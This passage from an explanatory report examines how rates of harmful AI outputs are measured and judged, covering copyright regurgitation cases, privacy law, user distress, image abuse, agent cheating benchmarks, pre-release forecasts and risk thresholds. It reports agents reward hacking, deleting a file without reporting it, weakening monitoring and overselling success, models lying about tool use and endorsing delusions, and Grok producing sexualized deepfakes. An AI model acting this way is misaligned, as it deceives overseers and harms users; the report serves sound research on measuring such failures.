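Judge Chhabria also warned that Meta's victory was narrow. He thought that companies would generally have to pay for copyrighted books because models can flood the market with competing books, a theory called market dilution. He ruled for Meta because the authors had presented no useful evidence of this, writing that "Courts can't decide cases based on general understandings." Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say* reports that the authors asked for permission to appeal in June 2026, arguing that judges had already disagreed about fair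 use in such cases.

If dilution counts as harm, a low rate of regurgitation does not rule out harm. A model could harm novelists by producing thousands of cheap novels without repeating a sentence of theirs. The US government rejects the dilution theory in the OpenAI litigation. Sag also rejects it, and stresses that Chhabria's discussion of it was not part of the decision's binding reasoning and that the parties had not briefed the issue.

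A company may lose on fair use even if its product never shows users any copied text. Ross Intelligence, a legal research startup, used summaries from the legal database Westlaw to train a competing search tool. The tool showed users court opinions, not Westlaw's summaries, but a trial judge rejected the fair use defence in February 2025 because Ross had used the material to build a competitor. The Third Circuit has since ruled against Ross too, but emphasized that the case was not about generative AI, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

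### OpenAI's argument from Google Books

OpenAI uses the low rates in the ChatGPT logs to argue that its purpose was legitimate and that it did not harm the market. Its main precedent is *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), in which the Second Circuit held that Google could scan millions of books and show short snippets of them in search results. The court accepted that the snippets would cost authors some sales but required a "meaningful or significant" effect on the market. OpenAI argues that "rare and isolated instances of regurgitation" have no such effect.

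In the Google case, researchers working for the authors spent weeks searching and obtained an average of 16% of a book. OpenAI compares this with the publishers' experts, who extracted an average of less than 4.4% of an article. It also points out that Google displayed text on purpose, whereas OpenAI's models are designed not to.

The comparison is somewhat persuasive, since the court did not count 16% against Google. The publishers' experts also needed over 250 million prompts, and the 4.4% figure excludes the articles from which they extracted nothing.

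But the two averages are not equivalent. Google's snippets were about an eighth of a page long, came from scattered parts of a book, and were hard to assemble into continuous text. Google also permanently blocked one snippet on every page and one page in every ten, more than a fifth of each book, so no amount of searching could reveal a whole book. OpenAI's safeguards don't set a comparable limit. An average of 4.4% could include articles that the experts extracted almost in full, and a better method might extract more.

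The two types of text also differ in how well they replace the original. A continuous 16% of a long news article might contain all that a reader wants, while a scattered 16% of a novel is almost useless to someone who wants to read it. However, most of the articles in the lawsuits are decades old, and few readers would otherwise have paid for them.

OpenAI also offers more direct evidence about the market. Its economist, Avi Goldfarb, analyzed data on individual users and found that people who started using ChatGPT did not visit the publishers' websites less as a result. OpenAI adds that the Times has more subscribers and higher revenue than ever. Those figures are weak evidence, because the Times might have grown even faster without ChatGPT. Goldfarb's study addresses that problem better, since it looks at what individual users did. The publishers' experts criticize the study, but OpenAI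 says they have not offered an analysis of their own.

The Supreme Court looks beyond present sales and also considers what would happen if the same kind of conduct became unrestricted and widespread. If that means many companies training models with safeguards like OpenAI's, copying might remain rare in each product while the total number of copies grew. The rate in ChatGPT is a poor guide, however, if it means companies training models without such safeguards.

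OpenAI also cites a proportion to defend ChatGPT's web browsing. It says that in more than 96% of the cases where the publishers allege that browsing made an unlawful copy, it received only a short snippet from Bing's search results. Unlike the rates from the logs, which describe what users saw, this figure describes what OpenAI received. The remaining cases, less than 4%, could still involve many articles if the total is large.

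In a footnote, OpenAI says that a claim about any particular output would need its own infringement analysis. The US government similarly wants courts to judge internal training separately from public outputs, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation*. This separation would protect training even if a model sometimes reproduces its training data. But it also weakens the argument that infringing outputs are too rare to matter, because if each use needs its own justification, millions of harmless conversations can't excuse one that contains an infringing copy.

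The publishers filed their opposition on 23 October 2026. Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments* reports that they accused OpenAI and Microsoft of wanting a world in which the companies can freely copy entire articles. This objection concerns the copies made for training, which included whole articles no matter how rarely ChatGPT repeats them. No ruling on fair use had appeared in these cases by 6 December.

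### Song lyrics and the choice of outputs

The music publishers suing Anthropic want Judge Eumi Lee to rule that the company infringed copyright in the lyrics of all 499 songs, by training Claude on them and through Claude's outputs. Anthropic argues that the lyrics were a tiny fraction of the web text it used and that training must be judged separately from outputs, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026). The lyrics' small share of the training data may suggest that Anthropic had no special interest in them, but it doesn't show how well Claude memorized them or how often users received them.

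Anthropic also argues that its users, not the company, cause any lyrics to appear. US courts often require a direct infringer to have made the copy by a deliberate act, such as pressing the button on a photocopier. If Judge Lee accepts this argument, Anthropic could avoid direct liability for Claude's outputs, whether they are rare or common. The Munich court held OpenAI, not its users, responsible, but it was applying German law.

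Anthropic says it had no particular need for the music publishers' lyrics. The publishers argue that, if so, it had no justification for copying them. According to the headline of PayAuthors' *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics* (2026), they also claim that Claude's lyric outputs "show why it copied them". To test that claim, we would want to know how often Claude supplied lyrics to people who asked for them. The 5 million records that the court ordered Anthropic to produce could help answer this, if they contain enough requests for lyrics.

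At a hearing on 21 October, Judge Lee seemed open to the argument that training on lyrics is fair use. Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says* reports that she also thought "mash-up" lyrics might qualify and asked how to divide up the case. By 30 October, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*, she was calling Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and complaining that she could not get clear answers about the categories of outputs at issue.

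Those categories affect any rate the parties might calculate. A single percentage for "lyrics" could include complete copies of a song, a few lines quoted in a discussion, and new songs that mix several old ones, though each may require a different legal analysis.

No ruling on these motions had appeared by 6 December. Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now* reports that in early November a judge dismissed claims against Anthropic over more than 20,000 songs but let the publishers amend them. That decision appears to be from a separate lawsuit.

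In January 2025, Judge Lee approved an agreement that settled one part of the dispute between Anthropic and the music publishers. Anthropic must keep its guardrails against lyric outputs in place while the lawsuit continues, and it must investigate and respond to any failures the publishers report. The agreement sets no acceptable failure rate, which avoids a dispute over what that rate should be, but its reporting procedure only addresses failures that the publishers discover.

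### The European test for personal data

European privacy regulators have come closer to making rarity a legal test. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, covers information about identifiable people but not anonymous information. In 2024 the Irish regulator asked the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, when an AI model trained on personal data counts as anonymous.

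The Board answered in Opinion 28/2024, adopted that December. A model is anonymous only if the likelihood that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training data directly from the model, and the likelihood that someone could obtain such data through queries, on purpose or by accident, are both "insignificant". Both assessments must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

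This test covers both provoked outputs and ordinary use. A developer can't pass it just by showing that personal data rarely appears in a log sample, because an attacker may use prompts that ordinary users wouldn't. But an extraction may not count if it would require an implausibly expensive attack. Regulators should consider the cost and time an attack would take, the available technology, and any additional information an attacker might have. A developer that releases a model's weights publicly may therefore need better evidence than one that gives only its own employees access.

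The Board left it to national regulators to assess each model and suggested evidence they could examine. They can check whether the developer removed personal data before training and used methods that reduce memorization. They can also look at how well the model resists known attacks, including attempts to make it reproduce its training data or to find out whether that data included a particular person's.

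The opinion sets no numerical limit, and the choice of denominator could change the result. If an easy attack can extract the private details of 100 people from a model trained on data about 100 million, the risk to a randomly chosen person is one in a million. But an attacker is certain to obtain someone's details, and the risk to those 100 people is high. A regulator could hardly call this model anonymous, since it demonstrably reveals information about identifiable people.

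A model that fails the test can still be legal, but the GDPR continues to apply to it, so the developer needs a legal basis for processing the data and must respect people's rights over it. The word "insignificant" therefore determines only whether the GDPR applies, and the regulator must still decide whether the developer has complied.

The Board said that whether a model contains personal data depends on whether anyone could realistically extract it. In July 2024, the data protection authority in Hamburg had argued that large language models don't store personal data at all, because they break text into tokens and keep only statistical relationships between them. The Board's approach fits the technical evidence better, since researchers have recovered long passages of text from models even though models store only numbers.

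### The US Copyright Office

In May 2025, the US Copyright Office released a pre-publication version of *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3: Generative AI Training*. In the report, which doesn't bind courts, the Office concluded that a model's weights may themselves be infringing copies of works whose protected expression the model has memorized. Like the Munich court, the Office treated memorization as potentially important even before a user receives any output.

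The Office gave more weight to outputs when it discussed fair use. Developers usually copy entire works for training, which tends to count against them when a court considers the amount copied. The Office thought this should count less if the developer effectively prevents the model from outputting protected material. OpenAI's safeguards and low rates are relevant to this argument, but the Office did not say how often a safeguard may fail and still count as effective.

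The Office also endorsed the theory of market dilution that Judge Chhabria discussed a month later. A developer with perfect filters could therefore still lose on the market factor if its model's original stories or songs displaced human ones. The Office expected some uses of copyrighted works in training to be fair and others not, depending on the works, their source, the purpose, and the controls on the outputs.

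## How often do other harmful behaviours occur, and who measures them?

Unlike copied text, most harmful outputs have no original that a computer can compare them with. To count how often chatbots encourage delusions or coding agents hide failed tests, someone has to define the harm, and people or AI models have to apply that definition to thousands or millions of records. Like the copyright figures, the resulting rates depend on the denominator and the sample, but they also depend on whether different reviewers would identify the same cases.

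### Users in distress

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how often ChatGPT users show three kinds of distress or dependence:

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) puts ChatGPT's weekly users at over 800 million, so 0.15% is at least 1.2 million people. Of the two suicide figures, the share of users counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also counts implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

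To estimate how often a harmful behaviour occurs, experts usually define what counts as a case, and an AI model uses their definition to classify a large sample of conversations. People then check a small number of its decisions, and the researchers correct the count for false alarms and missed cases, as in a search for copied text.

The number of flags that people check can limit precision more than the number of messages a classifier processes. Suppose a classifier flags 0.14% of users, and clinicians confirm 50 of the 100 flags they read. The estimated rate is 0.07%. But with only 100 flags checked, the true share of correct flags could be from 40% to 60%, so the rate could be from 0.056% to 0.084%. That range would be just as wide if the classifier missed nothing and had processed a billion messages.

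OpenAI consulted more than 170 clinicians but did not publish its classifier's error rates. It acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of real cases, and that its estimates "may change materially" as its methods develop. When the clinicians judged whether ChatGPT's answers were desirable, they agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from two people flipping coins.

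For ChatGPT's answers, as opposed to users' messages, OpenAI reported only relative improvements, not how often the answers fell short. In real conversations about mental health, an updated GPT-5 fell short of the desired behavior 65% less often than the August version. That could mean a drop from 10% to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%.

On a test of more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, the failure rate fell 89%, from 73% to 8%. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes selecting cases that existing models handle badly. This practice exaggerates improvement, because if we collect the questions that one model gets wrong, almost any other model will do better on them, even if it is no better overall.

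In June 2026, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI published rates of harmful behaviour in the answers themselves in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They used another model to grade real ChatGPT conversations from March. Per 100,000 answers, GPT-5.4 Thinking reinforced delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs 5.2 times, gave unsafe assistance involving self-harm 3.7 times, and encouraged harmful dependence 32.1 times.

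Dividing these rates by the shares of messages from October wouldn't show how often ChatGPT responds badly to a vulnerable user. The two sets of figures cover different models, users and months, and the model can encourage dependence in someone who hasn't shown any. For emotional attachment, the result would be 107%, because the rate of bad answers is 32.1 per 100,000 and the rate of worrying messages is 30 per 100,000.

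### Conversations that may undermine judgment

Sharma and colleagues, from Anthropic and the University of Toronto, studied disempowerment, a harm that is even harder to define. They consider people disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about it are false, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. An automated system rated 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations for their potential to cause each of these three effects.

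The most common severe problem was the potential to distort a user's view of reality, which appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. In some of these conversations, Claude endorsed elaborate stories of persecution with words like "CONFIRMED". About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. The researchers treat this vulnerability as a risk factor for disempowerment, not as disempowerment itself.

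These figures have little sampling error. A rate of one in 1,000 would mean 1,500 conversations, which gives a margin of error of about 5%. The main uncertainty is how often the potential becomes real harm. The researchers could see only single transcripts, so they usually didn't know whether a user believed what Claude said or acted on it. They did find some people who sent messages Claude had drafted and then regretted it, including one who wrote that "it wasn't me".

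Sharma and colleagues also looked at conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment seemed to become more common, but the researchers don't know why. One possible reason is that the kind of person who submits ratings may have changed.

Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, so a company that waited for complaints would miss many of them. Complaints are also weak evidence of frequency because they have no denominator. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving AI agents and rates 121 of them, or 3.4%, as severe. That is a share of the reports, and nobody knows how many uneventful sessions went unreported.

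### Images posted in public

Outsiders could study Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, because it posted its images publicly on the social network X. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, took a random sample of 20,000 from the more than 4.6 million images that Grok posted over 11 days from 29 December 2025, according to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026). With the help of AI, it classified 12,995 of them as sexualized, including 101 that seemed to show children. It then scaled up both counts:

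12,995 / 20,000 × 4.62 million ≈ 3 million sexualized images

101 / 20,000 × 4.62 million ≈ 23,000 sexualized images of children

If the sample was random, the first total has a margin of error of about 30,000 images, or 1%. The second total is less certain because it is based on 101 cases, and its 95% interval is about 19,000 to 28,000.

Classification errors would also affect the second total more. If the classifier had mistaken 0.1% of the other images for sexualized images of children, about 20 of the 101 would be false alarms, unless a person caught them. Twenty errors would change the total of 12,995 by only about 0.15%.

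The New York Times (2026) separately estimated that there were at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women over nine days, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. It analyzed 525,000 images from the first week of January, using one AI model to find images of women and another to decide whether they were sexual, then manually reviewed a selection. Its estimate works out to at least 200,000 images a day, compared with about 273,000 in the CCDH estimate. The two are broadly compatible, since CCDH also counted men and children and covered slightly different days.

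These images made up 65% of all the images that Grok posted on X during those 11 days, so they were not rare. The figure excludes images that users made privately and doesn't apply to later periods. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* notes that X restricted the feature on 14 January, while the separate Grok app reportedly continued to "undress" people in photographs. The count alone also doesn't show how many of the images depicted real people who had not consented.

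### Agents with a chance to cheat

AI agents carry out tasks by running commands and editing files, and they sometimes cheat to appear successful, which is known as reward hacking. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, reports the share of test runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rates for 20 models ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a file another team was still using and didn't report it.

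Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario five times. If that means roughly 125 runs per model, 0.8% corresponds to a single run. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. So the test clearly separates the best models from the worst, but it gives little information about the order of the best few. The average also doesn't show how cheating is distributed across scenarios. A model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, and so would one that cheats in 4% of runs in every scenario.

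None of these percentages measures how often agents cheat in ordinary use. The scenarios give agents an opportunity to cheat, which many ordinary tasks don't, and each scenario counts equally regardless of how often users assign similar tasks.

Small changes to a test can also greatly change the result. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any work by teammates. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. A company whose agents share their work might therefore see far more cheating than one whose agents work alone, even if both use the same model.

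The wording of the task also affects how often a model misbehaves. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told OpenAI's Astra model that it was being tested on "your ability to play chess". It secretly used a chess program in all 20 games. Hoang then added a definition of "your own ability" as what the model could work out by its own reasoning, and it used the program in none of five games. With only five games, a true rate as high as 45% could produce that result 5% of the time. But the drop from 100% is too large to be chance, and it suggests that the model may have understood the first prompt as allowing the program.

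Testers can also miss cheating. The UK government's AI Security Institute uses an AI monitor to look for it in test runs. The institute revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms and checked it against cases that people had found, but still describes its cheating rates as lower bounds.

In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study for the nonprofit research lab Transluce, Zhang (2026) examined about 8,600 real coding sessions. The sessions came from SWE-chat, a public dataset, and from Transluce's own staff. An AI judge looked for agents that oversold their success or, without permission, weakened the monitoring or review of their work. It called a case severe if the misbehavior was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as putting unreviewed code into a live product.

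| Severe behavior | SWE-chat sessions | Transluce's sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Weakening monitoring or review | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| Overselling success | 1.8% | 0.1% |

At the SWE-chat rate, Transluce's 3,671 sessions would have contained about 70 severe cases of weakened monitoring. The difference between that number and Transluce's actual count is too large to be due to chance. But the two groups of users may have used different models, set different tasks or supervised their agents differently, so even a rate from real use may not apply to another group.

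### Forecasting rates before release

OpenAI publishes results on difficult test prompts and also measures the same behaviors in real conversations. For GPT-5.4, sexual content that broke OpenAI's rules appeared in 6.7% of answers to the difficult prompts and 0.11% of answers in real conversations, about 60 times less often. For graphic violence, the figures were 16.9% and 0.014%, more than 1,200 times less often. Because these ratios differ so much, no single factor could convert the test results into rates in real use.

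The difficult prompts don't always show whether a behaviour is becoming more or less common either. They produced no extremist content from any of four successive models, while the rate in real use rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 answers, fell to 0.8, and then rose to 4.6.

Williams and colleagues tried to forecast how often a new model would misbehave in real use by replaying conversations. They took a random sample of conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model answer. A grader, GPT-5 Thinking, checked the new answers for 20 kinds of misbehavior, and the share it flagged became the forecast. After GPT-5.4's release, the researchers applied the same grader to real conversations.

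These are some of the results per 100,000 answers. The previous model was GPT-5.2:

| Behavior | Previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about the use of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Reinforcing delusions or mania | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
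| Unsafe answers about self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The replay correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple, which was its best result. Its worst prediction was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. This occurred 21 times as often as predicted. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay system and the real product, rather than to changes in what users asked. They base this on replays of GPT-5.4's own conversations, and estimate that a perfect copy of the product's environment would have reduced the largest error to a factor of about 2.5.

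The forecasts were too low for 12 of the 20 behaviors. For the 11 kinds of prohibited content, which include self-harm and emotional dependence, the predicted total was 29% below the observed total. A developer who used these forecasts to approve a release would have thought the model was safer than it was.

The replay predicted the direction of change better than difficult prompts did. Among comparable cases in which a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between successive models, the replay was right in 12 of 13 and the prompts in 7 of 13. But for GPT-5.4, the replay did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same. Many rates barely changed, so that assumption was hard to beat.

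Using the same grader before and after release makes the comparison fair, but it can't reveal the grader's mistakes. If the grader missed half of all harmful answers both times, the forecast could match the observed rate even though both were half the true rate.

Models are also less likely to recognize a replay as a test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it identified 99% to 100% of ordinary tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. A model in a replay therefore has fewer clues that could make it behave differently, though this doesn't prove that it behaves exactly as it would in a real conversation.

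Replaying conversations will usually miss very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of 1 million. OpenAI had about 200,000 conversations from GPT-5.2, which would contain 0.24 copied news articles on average at the rate its expert found. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the risky conversations and correcting for the selection, as in the stratified samples described earlier.

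### Who can check the figures

The organizations that publish these estimates differ in how much of the evidence others can see:

| Estimate | Denominator | Who holds the records | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distress among ChatGPT users | Weekly users, messages | OpenAI | The published totals |
| Disempowerment in Claude conversations | Conversations | Anthropic | The definitions and summaries |
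| Sexualized Grok images | Images posted on X | X, but the posts were public | A new sample, if they can collect the posts |
| Cheating by agents | Test runs | Gray Swan | Results by model and environment, not the test items |
| Misbehaving coding agents | Sessions | Transluce, with one public dataset | The public sessions |
| Forecasts for GPT-5.4 | Answers | OpenAI | The forecasts and analysis plan |

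There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. Users' conversations about suicide are private, and Gray Swan withholds its test items to keep them out of training data. But readers then have to trust the organization that did the counting. Faisal reports that Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

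Readers also need to know whether an organization chose its denominator before it saw the results. OpenAI avoided having to choose one for its figures on distress by publishing shares of both users and messages. Gray Swan tests every model on the same 25 scenarios, so it can't adjust the denominator to suit a particular model, but its choice of scenarios still affects every score.

The GPT-5.4 forecasts have the clearest record. On 6 March 2026, before the model's release, the researchers registered their predictions, list of behaviors and statistical tests. After the release, they improved the replay system and registered their final predictions on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the results.

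The researchers later corrected two mistakes, which made their method look worse. In the April version, the replay gave better estimates than the difficult prompts for eight of nine behaviors, but after the corrections it did so for only six. They say the corrected comparison does not count as confirmation of their hypothesis because they already knew the results by then. Outsiders can see how the conclusions changed but can't regrade the conversations.

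The sample also excluded business customers, Temporary Chats, conversations with attached files, and people who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. These exclusions could raise or lower the measured rates, and several resemble the gaps in the 20 million conversations from the copyright cases.

Outsiders can run a similar replay with WildChat, a public collection of 1 million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Users shared these conversations in return for free access to ChatGPT models. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replayed about 100,000 of the conversations with five OpenAI models. About 95% of the predicted rates were within a factor of 11 of the rate in real use. That is accurate enough to distinguish a behavior that occurs once in 1,000 answers from one that occurs once in 100,000, but not to verify a company's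 claim that it has halved a rate.

The predictions were much worse for agentic behaviors, such as lying about tools, because WildChat consists mostly of short chats. Sheahan and Carroll could discover this only by comparing the predictions with OpenAI's private data. Someone who replays WildChat with another company's model can also estimate a rate, but can't tell how far it is from the rate in real use unless the company makes the same comparison.

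## How is an acceptable rate set?

A developer that knows how often its model produces a harmful output still has to decide whether that is too often. The simplest method is to choose a tolerable number of cases and divide it by the volume of use:

tolerable rate = tolerable number of cases / volume of use

Suppose a chatbot holds 100 billion conversations a year, or about two a week for each of a billion users. Its developer would accept 100,000 short copied passages a year, because each costs a publisher very little, but at most one output a year that contributes to a death.

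| Output | Tolerable cases per year | Tolerable rate | Harmless conversations needed to show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short copied passage | 100,000 | 1 in 1 million | 3 million |
| Contribution to a death | 1 | 1 in 100 billion | 300 billion |

The last column applies the rule of three at 95% confidence. In the second row, the result equals the chatbot's total output over three years.

At this volume, the rate that OpenAI's expert found for news articles, one in 830,000 conversations, would produce about 120,000 copies a year, slightly more than the developer allows. The same model would pass if the developer allowed 200,000. The division doesn't determine how many cases the developer should allow.

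Most dangerous answers don't lead to a death, so the calculation for deaths needs another factor:

tolerable rate = tolerable number of deaths / (volume of use × chance that one such output leads to a death)

If one in 1,000 unsafe answers about self-harm led to a death, the developer could tolerate 1,000 of these answers a year, or one in 100 million conversations. We can also start from a measured rate. OpenAI's grader found 3.7 unsafe answers about self-harm per 100,000 answers from GPT-5.4. At one answer per conversation, the invented chatbot would give 3.7 million of them a year. For this rate to cause no more than one death a year, at most one in 3.7 million of these unsafe answers could lead to a death. That assumption may be far too optimistic, but nobody has measured how often such answers lead to deaths.

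This formula gives small companies a looser limit. If a company with 100 million conversations a year tolerates one death a year, its limit is one death per 100 million conversations, a thousand times the larger company's limit. A thousand such companies would together have the same volume as the larger company but could cause 1,000 deaths a year while staying within their limits. A regulator would have to either choose one number of tolerated deaths for the whole industry or set the rate directly.

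### Comparing harm with the cost of prevention

Negligence law avoids choosing a number of cases by asking whether prevention would have been worth its cost. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge had broken loose and sunk with nobody aboard, and a federal appeals court had to decide whether its owner should have kept an attendant on it. Judge Learned Hand proposed that leaving out a precaution is negligent if

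B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm and L is the size of the loss.

Suppose a filter costs $2 million a year and stops every harmful output of one kind. If it stops 100,000 copied passages a year that would each cost a publisher $1, it costs 20 times the harm it prevents, so a developer may leave it out. If it stops one output a year that would lead to a death, the developer has to install it, provided we value a life at about $13 million, close to the figure the US Department of Transportation uses. A filter that stopped only half of these fatal outputs would prevent $6.5 million in expected harm a year and would still be worth its cost.

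This test doesn't set a fixed rate. If the price of the filter fell to $50,000, the developer would have to use it against copied passages too, even if they were no more common or harmful than before. So it can be negligent to accept a rate that was reasonable a year earlier. The test also doesn't decide copyright claims, because a company can infringe without being careless.

### Limits in aviation and British safety law

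Aviation regulators set numerical limits on the probability of a failure, and the limits are lower for worse failures. For large aircraft, the limit per flight hour is about one in a billion for a failure that would normally destroy the plane or kill most people aboard, one in 10 million for a failure that could kill or seriously injure a few people, and one in 100,000 for a failure that mainly makes the crew's work much harder.

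The European Union Aviation Safety Agency explains the origin of the first number in its guidance on the rule, AMC 25.1309. Serious accidents had historically happened about once in a million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems had caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed one such accident in 10 million hours. They then assumed, arbitrarily, that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, and gave each an equal share:

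1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000

So the number came from a historical accident rate, a rough proportion and a guess. It is still useful because every manufacturer knows it in advance and designs to the same limit.

A chatbot developer could divide its allowance in the same way. If it tolerated one death a year and listed 20 ways an answer might contribute to a death, each would be allowed one death every 20 years. This depends on the list being complete, because a kind of failure nobody thought of would have no limit and no tests.

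Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) sets limits per person instead. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), it suggests that a yearly risk of death above one in 1,000 is intolerable for workers, and above one in 10,000 for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them. It regards a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Between these limits, a risk is tolerable only if the people responsible have reduced it as far as reasonably practicable.

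That duty is stricter than Hand's test. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner killed by a fall of earth, the Court of Appeal held that an employer may omit a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. The HSE valued preventing a death at about £1 million in 2001. At that value, Hand's test would let a company refuse to spend £2 million to save one life. The HSE would probably expect the company to spend it, because a cost of twice the benefit is hardly grossly disproportionate.

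The HSE's lowest limit would be generous for the invented chatbot. A yearly risk of one in a million for each of a billion users means 1,000 deaths a year, or one per 100 million conversations. Some users could also face a much higher risk than the average. If all 1,000 deaths occurred among 1.5 million suicidal users, 0.15% of the total, their risk would be one in 1,500, well above the limit for the public. A regulator that used the HSE's limits would have to apply them to the most vulnerable users, and would probably also want a limit on total deaths. The HSE has a separate limit for accidents that kill 50 or more people at once, but it would not cover 1,000 separate deaths.

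### Why testing can't demonstrate one in a billion

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that testing can't show that software meets aviation's limit. By the rule of three, a tester would need 3 billion hours without a failure, which is about 342,000 years for one computer or 342 years for a thousand.

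Butler and Finelli also rejected the usual shortcuts. Engineers can record how the failure rate falls as they fix bugs and extend the trend, but a trend observed at high failure rates is weak evidence that the software has reached one in a billion. Engineers can also combine several systems. If two independent pumps each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only about once in 10 billion hours. But two copies of a program contain the same bugs, and even programs written by different people may fail on the same difficult inputs. In a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, failures coincided among 27 separately written versions of a program far more often than they would have if the versions failed independently. Testing whether two versions fail independently at these rates would also take too long.

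Aviation regulators have largely accepted this conclusion. Although their industry has the best-known numerical limit, they don't ask manufacturers for a software failure rate to compare with it. They instead require a development process that becomes stricter as the possible consequences become worse.

Multiplying the failure rates of AI safeguards gives the right overall rate only if the safeguards fail independently. Suppose a model refuses 99.9% of dangerous requests and a filter stops 99.9% of the dangerous answers that remain. If the two fail independently, one dangerous request in a million succeeds. But a user who asks for the answer in code might get past both. If one dangerous request in 10,000 succeeds this way, the real rate is at least a hundred times the calculated one.

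The argument about time is weaker for chatbots, because they accumulate experience much faster than aircraft do. The invented chatbot holds 3 billion conversations in 11 days. If a harm is easy to recognize in a log, the developer can learn soon after release whether it occurs less than once in a billion conversations. That evidence comes too late for the decision to release the model, and the logs won't show a death that happens after the user closes the chat. Developers also replace their models every few months, and a record of harmless conversations with the old model doesn't automatically apply to the new one.

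### Comparison with people

Another way to set a limit is to ask how often people cause the same harm. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, compares its crashes with those of human drivers. *Will AI Harm Us?* (Skorburg, 2026) reports that by June 2026 its cars had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver and had 82% fewer injury crashes than people on the same roads.

This comparison is much more informative about injuries than about deaths. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organization RAND calculated that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that they were no deadlier than human drivers. Americans then had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so human drivers would average about three deaths over Waymo's total distance. With so few expected deaths, chance could hide a fairly large difference.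 Injury crashes are much more common, so the same distance allows a good estimate of their rate.

The result also depends on which people we compare with. An average for all drivers includes drunk and exhausted ones. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a higher standard by requiring the government's safety principles to aim for cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers".

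A human baseline is fairly easy to obtain for copied text, as Aerni and colleagues showed. It is harder for advice about suicide, because the right comparison depends on what each user would otherwise have done. A chatbot may do worse than a trained counsellor but better than a web search or having nobody to talk to. A chatbot can also make the same mistake with thousands of people on the day of a bad update, whereas counsellors mostly make their mistakes separately. Two systems with the same average rate may therefore differ in how much harm they do on their worst day.

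### Grades for chatbots

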